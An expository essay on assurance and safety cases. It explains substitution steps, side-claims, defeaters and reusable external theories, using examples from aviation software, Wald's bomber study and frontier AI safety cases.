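# Substitution steps and external theories in assurance arguments: from measured quantities to the properties that matter

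## Assurance cases and the gap between what is measured and what matters

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The evidence concerns things people can observe, such as test results or a history of accidents, but the decision often depends on something nobody can observe yet. Suppose records show that no past cyberattack of a certain kind cost more than $1 billion in a week, and an analyst concludes that no future attack carried out with the help of AI will either. The analyst may well be right, but future losses caused by attackers with better tools are a different quantity from recorded past losses, so the argument must justify moving from one to the other. Assurance engineers call this move a substitution step.

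### Who writes a case, and where the practice comes from

The developer of a system normally writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a board or a regulator then decides whether the system may go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. Reviewers try to understand why the developer believes the system is safe and closely examine the parts that worry them, without rebuilding the case from scratch.

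Assurance cases developed in industries where one accident can kill many people. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that the British nuclear industry began to use safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957. The offshore oil industry followed after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%. It is hard to say how much of that fall the safety cases caused. Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Most practitioners think they do, but some critics believe they create false assurance.

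Early safety cases were long narratives. In the late 1970s, British engineers had to assess an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and they could not find a good way to fit the computers into the narrative. They began to require an explicit argument that connected the evidence to the safety goals. Railways and medical device makers later adopted this structured form. Civil aviation instead follows guidelines for airborne software, DO-178C, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explain why meeting them is enough. Since 2011, the guidelines have mentioned an assurance case as one way to justify an alternative method.

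By 2024, academics, governments and developers such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) started from a Google DeepMind safety case and built a trial case for an AI coding agent at a fictional robotics company. They noted that AI developers do not yet supply their customers with safety cases.

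### Claims, argument and evidence

Claims are true-or-false statements about the system or its surroundings. The top claim states the critical property. Subclaims support it, further subclaims support those, and each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report, a measurement or a review. An argument step links each claim to its support and gives the reason the support is good enough. A diagram of the whole structure looks like a tree with its root at the top.

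Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give a small example. Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, are the originators of the method that the title names. In their example some engineers want to rely on a campaign of random tests, so they need the claim that the test process was sound. Three subclaims support it:

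- the test oracle, meaning whatever decides if an outcome is correct, is sound;
- the test procedure is sound;
- the software on test is the software that will actually run.

Each subclaim needs evidence. For the first, the engineers offer a report that they validated the oracle extensively on the previous version of the system. The requirements have changed slightly since then, and the report has no bearing on how the oracle handles the changed requirements. A faulty oracle could have received the same report as a sound one, so the evidence does not discriminate between the claim and its negation. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that without further information it is worth nothing here. The validation was honest and correctly done, but like the analyst with the cyberattacks, the engineers had true evidence about something closely related to what they needed to show, not about the thing itself.

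### Five kinds of step

In a traditional case an argument step can take any shape. Assurance 2.0 permits five, which its authors call building blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for example one subclaim for each component, hazard or operating mode.
- Substitution supports a claim about one property or object by a claim about another, as when engineers prove something about a model and conclude that it holds for the real system.
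- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning, such as a limit on the probability of a particular kind of loss in place of "the system is safe".
- Calculation derives a claim from other claims by computing it, for example an average retrieval time from the speeds of two kinds of memory and how often the system uses each.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to the evidence for it.

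These steps tend to appear in a regular order. Near the top, concretion steps make the claims more precise. Substitution steps then move from claims about abstract descriptions of the system to claims about its implementation, with decomposition wherever the argument has to branch. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that evidence normally enters at the bottom in two steps. Evidence incorporation supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence is ("we reviewed the requirements"). A substitution step, usually based on a theory external to the argument, then yields a useful claim, which states what the evidence means ("the requirements correctly describe the behaviour we want").

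In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the five blocks from an empirical analysis of how real cases were put together. A year later, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks*, Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield (2015) added software and a visual guide, the "Helping hand", for choosing among them. A catalogue derived this way summarises good practice, but it can have gaps. When Rushby reviewed the types of decomposition published by Adelard, the firm that Bloomfield co-founded, he was surprised to find no entry for decomposition by hazard, one of the most common ways to organise a safety argument. He acknowledged that Adelard might have included it under decomposition by environment.

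### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the subclaims together guarantee the parent claim, and inductive if they only suggest it. (Mathematical induction, despite its name, is deductive.) People easily mistake an inductive decomposition for a deductive one. For example, showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe does not show that the aeroplane is safe, because safe parts can combine into a dangerous whole. A decomposition of timing can be deductive. If three subsystems run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the system meets a limit of 10 milliseconds, provided that the mechanism joining them adds no more than 1 millisecond.

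That proviso is a side-claim: an extra claim that must hold for the step to go through. With W for the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ for the subclaims, C for the parent claim and ⊃ for "implies", a deductive step has the form

(W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) ⊃ C.

Logically, W is another subclaim, but Bloomfield and Rushby write it separately to draw attention to the conditions on the reasoning. In a decomposition over hazards, for instance, the side-claim is that the developers have found all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination. This claim needs its own support, perhaps evidence that a competent team used a recognised method of hazard analysis.

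The engineers who built the first structured cases did not ask for this much. They accepted that their arguments would be inductive because they knew that nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. According to Rushby, there is no generally accepted way to grade an inductive argument, so reviewers have no clear criterion for passing or failing a step. Writers are tempted to add reassuring material just in case, which makes the argument longer and harder to check for an uncertain benefit.

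In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want every step to be deductive where possible, because every inductive step leaves an unidentified doubt. If the subclaims do not guarantee the parent claim, either the reasoning is wrong or something is missing, and in a safety argument the missing thing may be a flaw in the system. The writer should identify and state what is missing. If that is impossible, the writer must mark the gap and give it special attention.

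None of this makes the conclusion certain, because the premises of an assurance case are at best very plausible, and a valid argument from plausible premises has only a plausible conclusion. The analyst could also make the argument valid without making it any stronger, by adding the side-claim "if past attacks stayed under the limit, future attacks will too". But the side-claim makes the doubtful assumption explicit, so a reviewer can ask what supports it.

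### An objection to deductivism

Assurance 2.0 treats a completed argument as an informal proof, an approach known as natural language deductivism. The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced that name as a criticism. Informal arguments, such as those in debates, often give reasons that support a conclusion without entailing it, so recasting them all as deductions misdescribes them. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they are setting a standard only for one special kind of informal argument, meant to leave no credible doubt unexamined, and they adopt Govier's label "with pride". Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because facts about how people argue elsewhere do not refute a rule about how engineers should argue for safety.

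Engineers may not be able to follow the rule. Rushby himself called the proposal radical in 2015 and left open whether it was feasible. For AI, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues instead that assurance needs a mixture of deductive, inductive, statistical and analogical reasoning, along with abduction (inference to the best explanation), each suited to a different part of the problem.

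Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Bloomfield and Rushby do not object to statistics; they recommend putting the probability inside the claim ("the system fails on fewer than one demand in a million") and supporting it with an accepted statistical theory. The step can then be deductive, given side-claims that the theory applies. An argument by analogy can be treated the same way, but nearly all the doubt then falls on the side-claim that the two situations are alike enough, which may have little evidence behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby also raise a difficulty particular to AI. An assurance case can only set out reasons for safety that the design already contains, and a system produced by machine learning may lack the kind of structure that would supply such reasons, in which case no form of argument will help.

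### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. It may start as a vague sense that something is wrong with a step. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt a distinction from philosophy between two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, like the one the reviewer raised by asking about the changed requirements. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a test outcome that the oracle is known to have misjudged.

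In Assurance 2.0, developers attach defeaters to the tree at the exact point in doubt. While a defeater is open, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, however much other evidence there is for it. If investigation shows that the defeater is mistaken, the developers keep it and the argument that refutes it as commentary for later readers with the same doubt. If the defeater is correct, they have to repair the argument, and sometimes the system. Even then, the claim counts as unsupported rather than false, because a good objection to the reasons for a claim does not show that the claim is untrue.

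Some defeaters remain because the world is uncertain. A designer may build a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that this is enough for any expected mission, but three could still occur. The developers can accept this as a residual doubt, but they must do so deliberately and record it, after estimating how likely a third fault is and how bad its effects would be. If the risk is above the threshold for concern, they must remove or reduce the doubt. Smaller doubts can also add up. For example, if people have to judge by eye the questions that an automatic code checker cannot settle, ten such judgements might be tolerable but a hundred might not be.

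Work on the case may stop when the argument is indefeasible, meaning its developers and reviewers are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. This criterion is demanding and depends on how hard people have looked for such doubts. Developers want their system to pass, and people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, so Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to actively search for defeaters and suggest that a separate team might even argue the opposite case. They are wary of counting resolved defeaters, since anyone can inflate the number with trivial variants. They would rather judge the search as engineers judge a hazard analysis, by the record of the method and the diligence of those who applied it.

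## How a substitution step turns one claim into another

A substitution step has a single subclaim and a single parent claim. In the general form that Bloomfield and Rushby use, the subclaim is that model P has property A, and the parent claim is that model Q has property B. A model here is any description of the system, from some point of view and at some level of detail, such as a list of requirements, a simulator or the source code. Even a simple claim that a system performs correctly needs a document that defines "correctly". Bloomfield and Rushby also count a system's surroundings as part of it, so a model may describe the roads that a car uses or the people who attack a network. For the analyst with the cyberattack records, P describes past attacks and Q describes future attacks carried out with AI.

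Engineers can usually measure only the properties of detailed, low-level models, such as the percentage of objects that a vision system identifies correctly under test. The property they care about, such as the safety of a self-driving car, belongs to a much more abstract model. Arguments usually connect the two through a series of intermediate models, which tend to follow the stages of the system's design.

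Authors often write such a chain from the top down. They want to establish claim C, cannot support it directly, and look for a claim S that they can support. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, likewise describe substitution as replacing a claim with a similar one that is easier to assess. But the inference goes from S to C, and S being easier to assess is no reason to believe C.

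Definitions also differ on how close the two objects must be. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning, require an "equivalent" object. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) requires only a "similar" one. Both words remain vague until someone specifies in which respects the two objects must be alike.

### When only the model or only the property changes

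In most substitution steps, either the property or the model stays the same. Suppose engineers have shown that a program is correct with respect to its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from, and want to conclude that it is also correct with respect to its high-level requirements, which describe what the software is for. The property is correctness in both claims and only the model changes, so they have to show that the two sets of requirements are equivalent. They can do this informally by tracing each requirement in one set to its counterparts in the other, or formally by proving that a structure-preserving mapping connects the two.

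Rushby's 2015 report for SRI lists other steps of this kind. Under its 510(k) procedure, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers argue that a medical device is "substantially equivalent" to a different device for which the claim has already been established. Engineers argue similarly that a claim still holds after an upgrade. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) adds the example of a simulated system standing in for the target system.

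This kind of equivalence is always relative to a property. For example, a simulator may reproduce the order of a system's messages but get the delays between them badly wrong. Engineers could then use the simulator to support a claim about order, but not one about delay.

If the model stays the same and the property changes, the author has only one description to work with and needs a reason why anything with property A also has property B. This reason usually comes from a theory that experts developed outside the argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues describe a common variant, in which the author replaces the claim that a component has some property with the claim that it meets a set of requirements. The requirements must be well-defined, complete and valid, so that any component that meets them has the property. If no requirement covers fog, for example, a sensor can meet them all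 and still be unreliable on a foggy road.

### What the side-claim does

With only one subclaim, the form of a deductive step shrinks to

(W ∧ S) ⊃ C,

where W is again the side-claim. An equivalent form is W ⊃ (S ⊃ C), which brings out the role of W: once W is established, the author may move from S to C.

Suppose S is "the simulated brake controller responds within 50 milliseconds" and C is "the real brake controller responds within 50 milliseconds". S does not entail C, but adding the side-claim W, "the real controller is never slower than the simulated one", makes the step deductive. W is weaker than equivalence, since C would still follow if the real controller were much faster than the simulated one. Engineers who write W down can see that they need to prove only this weaker claim.

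If the engineers leave W out, nobody has to produce evidence about the simulator's timing. A reviewer who doubts the timing has no claim to challenge, and when somebody later fits a slower processor, nothing in the case prompts the engineers to recheck the comparison. Even so, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues say that they often omit side-claims from their own outlines for brevity, but that a real case would have to state and justify them.

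The wording of claims can also conceal an unstated side-claim. Suppose both claims in the example read "the controller responds within 50 milliseconds". The author might then treat them as one claim, with no step between them, although the evidence below concerns the simulated controller and the argument above concerns the real one. Software that checks the diagram would find every claim connected to its support. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, such an argument is logically valid because its parts fit together, but unsound because the lower part establishes a slightly different claim from the one the upper part uses.

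Sometimes W is present but too weak. There must then be some missing claim M that would complete the step:

(W ∧ M ∧ S) ⊃ C.

In a decomposition, the author can add M as another subclaim. A substitution step takes only one subclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding the extra claim either below the step or above it. Suppose the engineers ran the simulation only at normal battery voltage. To repair the argument below the step, they could also simulate low voltage and combine the two results into a stronger subclaim. To repair it above the step, they would use the existing step to support a weaker claim, that the real controller responds in time at normal voltage. They would then argue separately about low voltage, perhaps from tests on the real hardware, and combine the two claims above the step. The second repair leaves the original argument almost unchanged.

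### Measured claims and useful claims

Substitution matters most near the bottom of an assurance case, where it turns a measured claim (what the evidence is) into a useful claim (what the evidence means). For example, getting from the measured claim "no failures in n tests" to the useful claim "the system has a reliability of 0.99" requires a theory of testing.

Authors who go straight from the evidence to the useful claim mix two kinds of doubt. Doubts about the measured claim concern where the evidence came from, such as whether the test oracle was sound, whereas doubts about the useful claim concern what the results imply and remain even if the testers did everything right. *Understanding* (2026), which maps Assurance 2.0 onto the philosopher Elgin's account of knowledge, makes the related point that making such claims involves interpreting the evidence, not just listing it.

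Barrett and colleagues' trial argument about AI and cyberattacks shows how easily the two moves merge. Its evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for shutting down a dangerous AI system. A single evidence incorporation step leads from this test to a claim about real shutdowns, with the side-claim that the test represented real-world conditions. Barrett and colleagues then add a defeater, which is evidence that people will not follow the procedure under pressure. If the argument had a separate measured claim, "the procedure worked in the test", the defeater would affect only the move from that claim to the claim about real shutdowns.

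### From test coverage to unreachable code

Bloomfield and Rushby's standard example comes from aviation software. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's logic. A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and conditions are the true-or-false parts of a decision. As the testing company Rapita Systems sets out the criteria, the tests must

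- use every point of entry to the program and exit from it;
- make every decision come out in every possible way;
- make every condition both true and false;
- show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision independently.

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are carrying weight and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough to show that each condition affects this decision by itself. Both conditions are true in the first test, and a different condition is false in each of the other two. Comparing each of those two with the first shows the effect of the condition that changed. If ten conditions were joined by "and", eleven tests would be enough, although there are 1,024 combinations.

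*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (MC/DC), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), explains that the aviation guidelines of the time required MC/DC only for the most critical software. Nobody can test every possible input, and Hayhurst and colleagues hold that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not apply to software, so engineers instead measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise.

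The measured claim is "tests based on the requirements achieved MC/DC coverage", and the useful claim is "the program contains no unreachable code", meaning code that no input can cause to run. These claims are about different properties of the same program, and an external theory of this kind of testing connects them. Its basic idea is that tests cannot run unreachable code, so they never evaluate any decision inside it as true or false, and coverage is incomplete.

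Even this short inference needs several side-claims. The engineers must have measured coverage on the program that will run, because a compiler can add branches when it translates the source code. The tests must also use only inputs that the program can receive in service, because a test that calls a routine directly may run code that the rest of the program never calls. Under the definition of MC/DC, tests could also satisfy the criteria for decisions and conditions without reaching a line after an unconditional "return", because that line contains no decision. The aviation guidelines cover this case by separately requiring tests to execute every statement, but engineers who cite only MC/DC should explain how they deal with such lines.

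Bloomfield and Rushby use the same measurement to support a stronger useful claim, that the code contains no unintended functions. The measurement supports this claim only if the testers derived the tests from the requirements. If they had worked from the code instead, they might have found a forgotten debugging mode and written a test for it. The test would show that the mode is reachable, and coverage would be complete, but the code would still contain an unintended function. So one measured claim may support two useful claims, and each needs its own side-claims.

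### Wald's aircraft

Bloomfield and Rushby's most striking example comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour so that more of its aircraft would survive. Examination of damaged aircraft that had returned gave these figures:

| Section of aircraft | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
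| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of aircraft | 1.8 |

Of the three named sections, the fuselage had the most holes for its size, which might lead an analyst to the useful claim "armour on the fuselage will best improve survival". To reach that claim properly, the analyst must first write down a measured claim, and a natural attempt is "the fuselage has the heaviest damage". This is about damage, while the useful claim is about survival, so the argument needs a step that connects them. When looking for that step, the analyst notices that every aircraft in the table survived. The measured claim should have been that the fuselage is the part that can take the heaviest damage while the aircraft still gets home. The low figure for engines is now worrying, since aircraft with heavily damaged engines may have crashed and so be missing from the table.

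This second inference needs its own side-claim. The engines had about 38% fewer holes per square foot than the rest of the aircraft, but that could simply be because enemy gunners seldom hit engines. *Selection bias and bombers* (Cook, 2008) explains that Abraham Wald, the statistician credited with the insight in the story, ruled this out by assuming that gunners could not aim at a particular part of a bomber, so that hits fell at random. If hits fell at random, engines should have had as many holes per square foot as the rest of the aircraft, so the shortfall suggests that the missing holes were in aircraft that never returned.

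The step from "engine hits bring aircraft down" to "armour on the engines will best improve survival" is another substitution, with side-claims about what armour can stop and how its weight affects performance. Even if engine hits are the deadliest, armour might not stop them. Armour is also heavy, and too much of it makes an aircraft perform worse.

The popular version of the story is probably too neat. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the mathematician Bill Casselman finds "a solid germ of truth" in it but "very little evidence for the best bits". According to We Are The Mighty, a military history site, Wald worked out a method for estimating where the lost aircraft had been hit and used the estimates to judge how dangerous hits to different parts were, rather than simply telling the services to armour the places without holes. This version is more useful for an assurance argument because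 it shows that an analyst who notices that some aircraft are missing still needs a way to estimate what happened to them.

### Aces, red cards and ravens

A useful claim can look well supported because it follows from a claim that the evidence supports, even when the evidence has no bearing on the useful claim. Suppose somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack and truthfully reports that it is an ace. The report supports the claim that the card is the ace of hearts, raising its probability from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the report does not support the claim that the card is red. Half of all cards and half of the aces are red, so the probability is one half both before and after the report.

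Each step seemed good, since the report supported "ace of hearts" and "ace of hearts" entails "red". But "ace of hearts" combines a claim about the card's rank with a claim about its suit. The report supported only the claim about rank, while the conclusion depends only on the suit. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that evidence meant to establish a claim with several parts must establish each part. They also conclude that assessors should judge the weight of the evidence for the useful claim ("the card is red"), however well it supports the measured claim ("the card is an ace").

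Even evidence about the right objects can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby repeat an example from the statistician I. J. Good in which seeing a black raven counts against the claim that all ravens are black, rather than weakly supporting it. In the example, we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and get a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, where the claim is false. A substitution step therefore has to take account of how the observer came to make an observation and which alternatives are possible, because what the observation means depends on both.

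### The gaps a step may cross

Since a substitution step can change the property or the model, it helps to ask exactly what differs between the subclaim and the parent claim. In one experiment, Bloomfield, Rushby and others had language models break claims down into an object, a property and an environment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI systems such as robots, recommends that the top claim specify the version of the system, the range of tasks and the conditions of operation, among other things. It also warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the items are valid within different limits. Five kinds of gap cover the examples so far:

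| What changes | A step that crosses the gap | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Property | From MC/DC coverage to the absence of unreachable code | Any program with the first property also has the second |
| System | From a simulated brake controller to the real one | The real controller is never slower |
| Environment | From a shutdown test to a real emergency | People will act under pressure as they did in the test |
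| Population | From damage on returning aircraft to damage on all aircraft that were hit | An aircraft's chance of returning did not depend on where it was hit |
| Time | From past losses to future losses | Whatever limited past losses will go on limiting them |

The obvious reading of Wald's table fails because the side-claim about the aircraft is false. In the general form, the first row changes A into B and the other four change P into Q, because a model can describe surroundings, groups and periods as well as machines. The categories overlap; for example, a later time often brings a different environment. They are useful mainly as a checklist.

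One step often crosses several gaps. Barrett and colleagues' trial argument contains the step with which the analyst began. Its subclaim is that no past cyberattack of a new type caused a loss of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. Its parent claim is that no new type of attack carried out with AI will cause harm of more than $1 billion over seven days. Between the two claims, "loss" has become "harm", the past has become the future, and ordinary attackers have become attackers with AI. An author could split the step into three:

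1. Past attacks caused no recorded loss above the limit, so they caused no harm above it. The side-claim is that the records are complete and that financial loss captures the harm.
2. Past attacks caused no harm above the limit, so future attacks by similar attackers will not either. The side-claim is that targets will not become more valuable or harder to defend.
3. Future attacks by similar attackers will stay below the limit, so attacks with AI will too. The side-claim is that AI will not enable attackers to do more damage in a week.

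After the split, each side-claim needs a different kind of evidence, although the split itself supplies none. An accountant could examine the first, but the second needs someone who knows how targets and defences are changing. The third is very close to the conclusion of the whole safety case, that the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If only the record of past attacks supports it, the argument is nearly circular, which is much harder to notice when one broad side-claim covers all three gaps.

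The aviation guidelines apply a similar idea to requirements. For software at the three more critical levels, A to C, developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements, so the argument can go from the code to the low-level requirements and from there to the high-level ones. At the less critical Level D, developers must write only the high-level requirements, so the argument has to go from the code to those requirements in one step. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the side-claim to be harder to justify for this long step than for either of the shorter ones.

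## What external theories and standard argument patterns supply

Writing the side-claim for a substitution step often requires specialist knowledge. For example, arguing from test coverage to the absence of unintended functions requires knowing how coverage tools work and what compilers do to a program. Bloomfield and Rushby do not expect the people who write or review a case to be experts in every such subject, so they propose using external theories, which are bodies of knowledge that specialists develop and assess outside the argument. The writer then cites the relevant theory to justify a step.

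Any single topic is a candidate for an external theory if it has "its own methods, knowledge, notations and documentation". *CLARISSA* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples hazard analysis, fault tolerance, formal verification, human review and static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it. A theory explains why test results of a given kind support a claim. Models and evidence files are also outside the argument but are not theories, because a model describes the system and an evidence file holds test results and a record of where they came from.

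Authors who do not refer to a theory often invent one without noticing. The engineers who relied on random tests used three subclaims, about the oracle, the procedure and the software on test, to support the claim that their test process was sound. To make that step deductive, they also needed the side-claim that nothing else could spoil the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the engineers were then constructing a theory of sound testing inside a case about something else. If specialists worked on the theory separately, they would probably find more than three threats to sound testing, and other projects could use the result.

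An external theory is still part of the assurance case, and someone has to assess it by the methods of its own field. But when many projects use the same theory, that assessment may become generally accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby then call the theory "pre-certified". Reviewers of later cases check that it suits the system and that the author has applied it properly, without reassessing the theory itself.

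### What a theory of MC/DC testing contains

In the theory of MC/DC testing that Varadarajan and colleagues outline, the measured claim is that the tests achieved excellent MC/DC coverage. The useful claim is that the code contains no unintended function. An author who uses the theory gets five things from it:

- The reason the step holds. If every test comes from a requirement, and the tests together exercise all of the program's logic, then the program has no logic that the requirements do not account for.
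- The evidence the step needs. The developers must supply low-level, high-level and integration tests, an analysis of how well the tests cover the requirements, and measurements of code coverage.
- The side-claims. The author must justify treating full coverage as equivalent to the absence of unintended functions in this particular program.
- The limits of use. The tests must come from the requirements and cover all of them. This is a precondition: a side-claim that the author must establish before applying the theory at all.
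- A ready argument with blanks to fill in, including places for the defeaters that experts already know about.

An author should use the whole theory, not a summary of it. Varadarajan and colleagues also give a one-line version, in which MC/DC testing is "equivalent" to showing that a program has no unreachable code. An author who remembered only that version would overlook lines after an unconditional "return", which the full theory covers by also requiring statement coverage.

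The blanks are easiest to see in the same team's theory of static analysis. Its top claim is that tool T guarantees, by static analysis of code C, that the code has property P in environment E. Filling in the blanks for a particular system is called instantiation. The team instantiated the theory for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot, as part of a case that the software was fit for surveillance flights inside a fixed boundary. They replaced T with "Checker Framework", an analysis tool, and C with "ArduCopter", then attached the evidence that the theory requires. The complete case used four theories.

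### Two ways to argue that Tim is a safe driver

Michael Holloway of NASA wrote a small example for a tutorial on assurance cases, which Bloomfield and Rushby use to explain their own approach. A teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father wants an assurance case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. Holloway's argument has four main parts:

- Tim meets all the legal requirements for driving.
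- He has never had an accident.
- People regard him as a safe driver.
- Nothing is happening in his life that might make him drive worse than usual.

Jon's father can follow this argument in a minute and could check most of it with a few phone calls. But he might wonder why Holloway chose these four topics and whether they are enough. To answer, somebody would have to discuss accident statistics and the risk factors for young male drivers. Holloway includes some of this material in the argument, but if he included all of it, the father would have trouble finding the four claims. A father who wrote the argument himself might also leave out something that an expert would think of. None of the four topics concerns how Tim drives with a friend in the car, for example, although Jon will be sitting next to him. (Holloway meant only to illustrate what an argument looks like, as Bloomfield and Rushby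 acknowledge.)

In their version, road safety researchers write a separate theory of safe driving by young men, which might well identify the same four properties. The argument then becomes a single substitution step from "Tim has the four properties" to "Tim is a safe driver". Both claims use the same model, young men's driving, and only the property changes. The side-claims are that the theory applies to Tim and that it is credible, given who wrote it, who reviewed it and where people have used it before. The statistics stay in the theory and don't appear in the argument. Further theories would cover the safety of Tim's car and the hazards of the route.

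The father now has better reasons than he could have found himself, and other parents can use the same theory. The experts can revise it when new accident figures come out, although somebody must then check whether the argument about Tim still works. But the father no longer has the reasons in front of him to question one by one, as he does in Holloway's version, and mainly has to decide whether to trust the experts. If they studied only drivers of small cars and Tim drives a van, the father will not notice unless he reads the theory or the experts have stated the limit as a side-claim.

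Neither version proves that Tim is safe, since some young men with all four properties will still crash. To make the step deductive, the experts would have to support a more modest claim, perhaps that such drivers have fewer than a certain number of accidents per million miles. The father could then decide whether that was safe enough. This is an advantage of the separate theory, because he could never have worked out the number from what he knows about Tim.

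### Patterns and templates

Engineers were reusing arguments long before Assurance 2.0. In 1997 Tim Kelly and John McDermid, of the University of York, proposed safety case patterns, borrowing the idea from programmers' design patterns. An argument pattern is a diagram of an argument that has worked before, with placeholders for the details of the system. Many engineers draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which calls claims "goals", argument steps "strategies" and evidence "solutions". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a 2014 finding that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

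An assurance case template generalizes the same idea and can cover the whole case for a class of products. Engineers can derive one from a standard, as Chowdhury and colleagues did in 2017 with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. *New Standards for Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Wassyng, Joannou and colleagues, separates the qualities of a good assurance case from those that a template specifically needs, and discusses acceptance criteria for templates. An acceptance criterion states how good the evidence must be. If the template includes it, the developers know it before they have any results, so they cannot quietly lower it to fit the results.

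Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance*, compare their theories to GSN patterns and assurance case templates. They set conditions that an author must meet before and after applying a theory. The preconditions come first. Afterwards, the author must have

- supplied all the evidence that the theory demands;
- matched each blank with the right kind of thing, so that a tool's name does not end up where a property should be;
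- dealt with every defeater listed in the theory, either by refuting it or by showing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difference between a theory and a bare pattern with an analogy from programming. A bare pattern is like a macro, a piece of text that is pasted into a program wherever its name appears. Filling in the pattern produces more argument, and reviewers have to justify every step as if the author had written it from scratch. A theory's template is like a subroutine, a piece of code that a programmer writes and tests once and that other parts of the program then call. The template comes with the justification for its steps, but reviewers still have to check the side-claims, the evidence and what the author put into the blanks.

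The difference between using a theory and using a pattern depends mainly on whether somebody competent has already justified the steps in general. The diagram does not settle this, since software may copy all of a theory's steps into it or show only a reference to them. The contrast with GSN patterns is also less sharp than the analogy suggests, because a careful author can publish a pattern with notes on when it applies and why it works. With enough of these notes and a proper review, the pattern would be a theory in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

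### Automatic assembly in Clarissa

If a theory states exactly what it needs, a computer can do some of the work of applying it. Clarissa is a set of prototype tools for Assurance 2.0, developed in a project led by Honeywell with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of the tools, the Synthesis Assistant, builds candidate arguments from five inputs:

- a top claim in a formal language;
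- a description of the system and of the documents and code that belong to it;
- a library of theories;
- possible defeaters;
- whatever evidence is available.

The assistant produces a diagram and a written summary. Other Clarissa tools translate a case into a logic program and check, for example, whether the author has instantiated each theory correctly and whether the properties in different theories conflict.

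Varadarajan and colleagues demonstrated how this could help with software that changes often. They simulated an update that made a program depend on a version of log4j, a widely used software library, that had a known security flaw. A connected tool detected the change and reran the static analysis, which reported that the program no longer had one of its security properties. The assistant then generated a defeater with its own supporting argument and attached it to the failed claim. A team that updated its assurance case by hand every few months might have left the old claim in place until the next review.

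The demonstration makes a good case for checking evidence automatically, but gives less support to the team's description of building cases from theories as a "seamless, error-free process". The software can detect that an author has put the wrong kind of thing into a blank, but not that a theory is false or lacks a necessary side-claim, so it will apply a mistaken theory to many systems at once. The assistant also needs a library of reusable theories. *Understanding* notes that automatic assembly saves no effort in a field that does not yet have them.

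### Standards as theories

A standard can also serve as a theory. *DesCert* (2022) describes how DO-178C, the guidelines for airborne software, sets objectives according to the severity of the hazard, from catastrophic at Level A to minor at Level D. An author can therefore argue by substitution that software meeting the Level A objectives has a probability of catastrophic failure of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. The corresponding probability for Level D is 10⁻³. However, the 10⁻⁹ figure comes from aircraft certification regulations, and DO-178C itself does not assign a failure rate to software that meets a given level.

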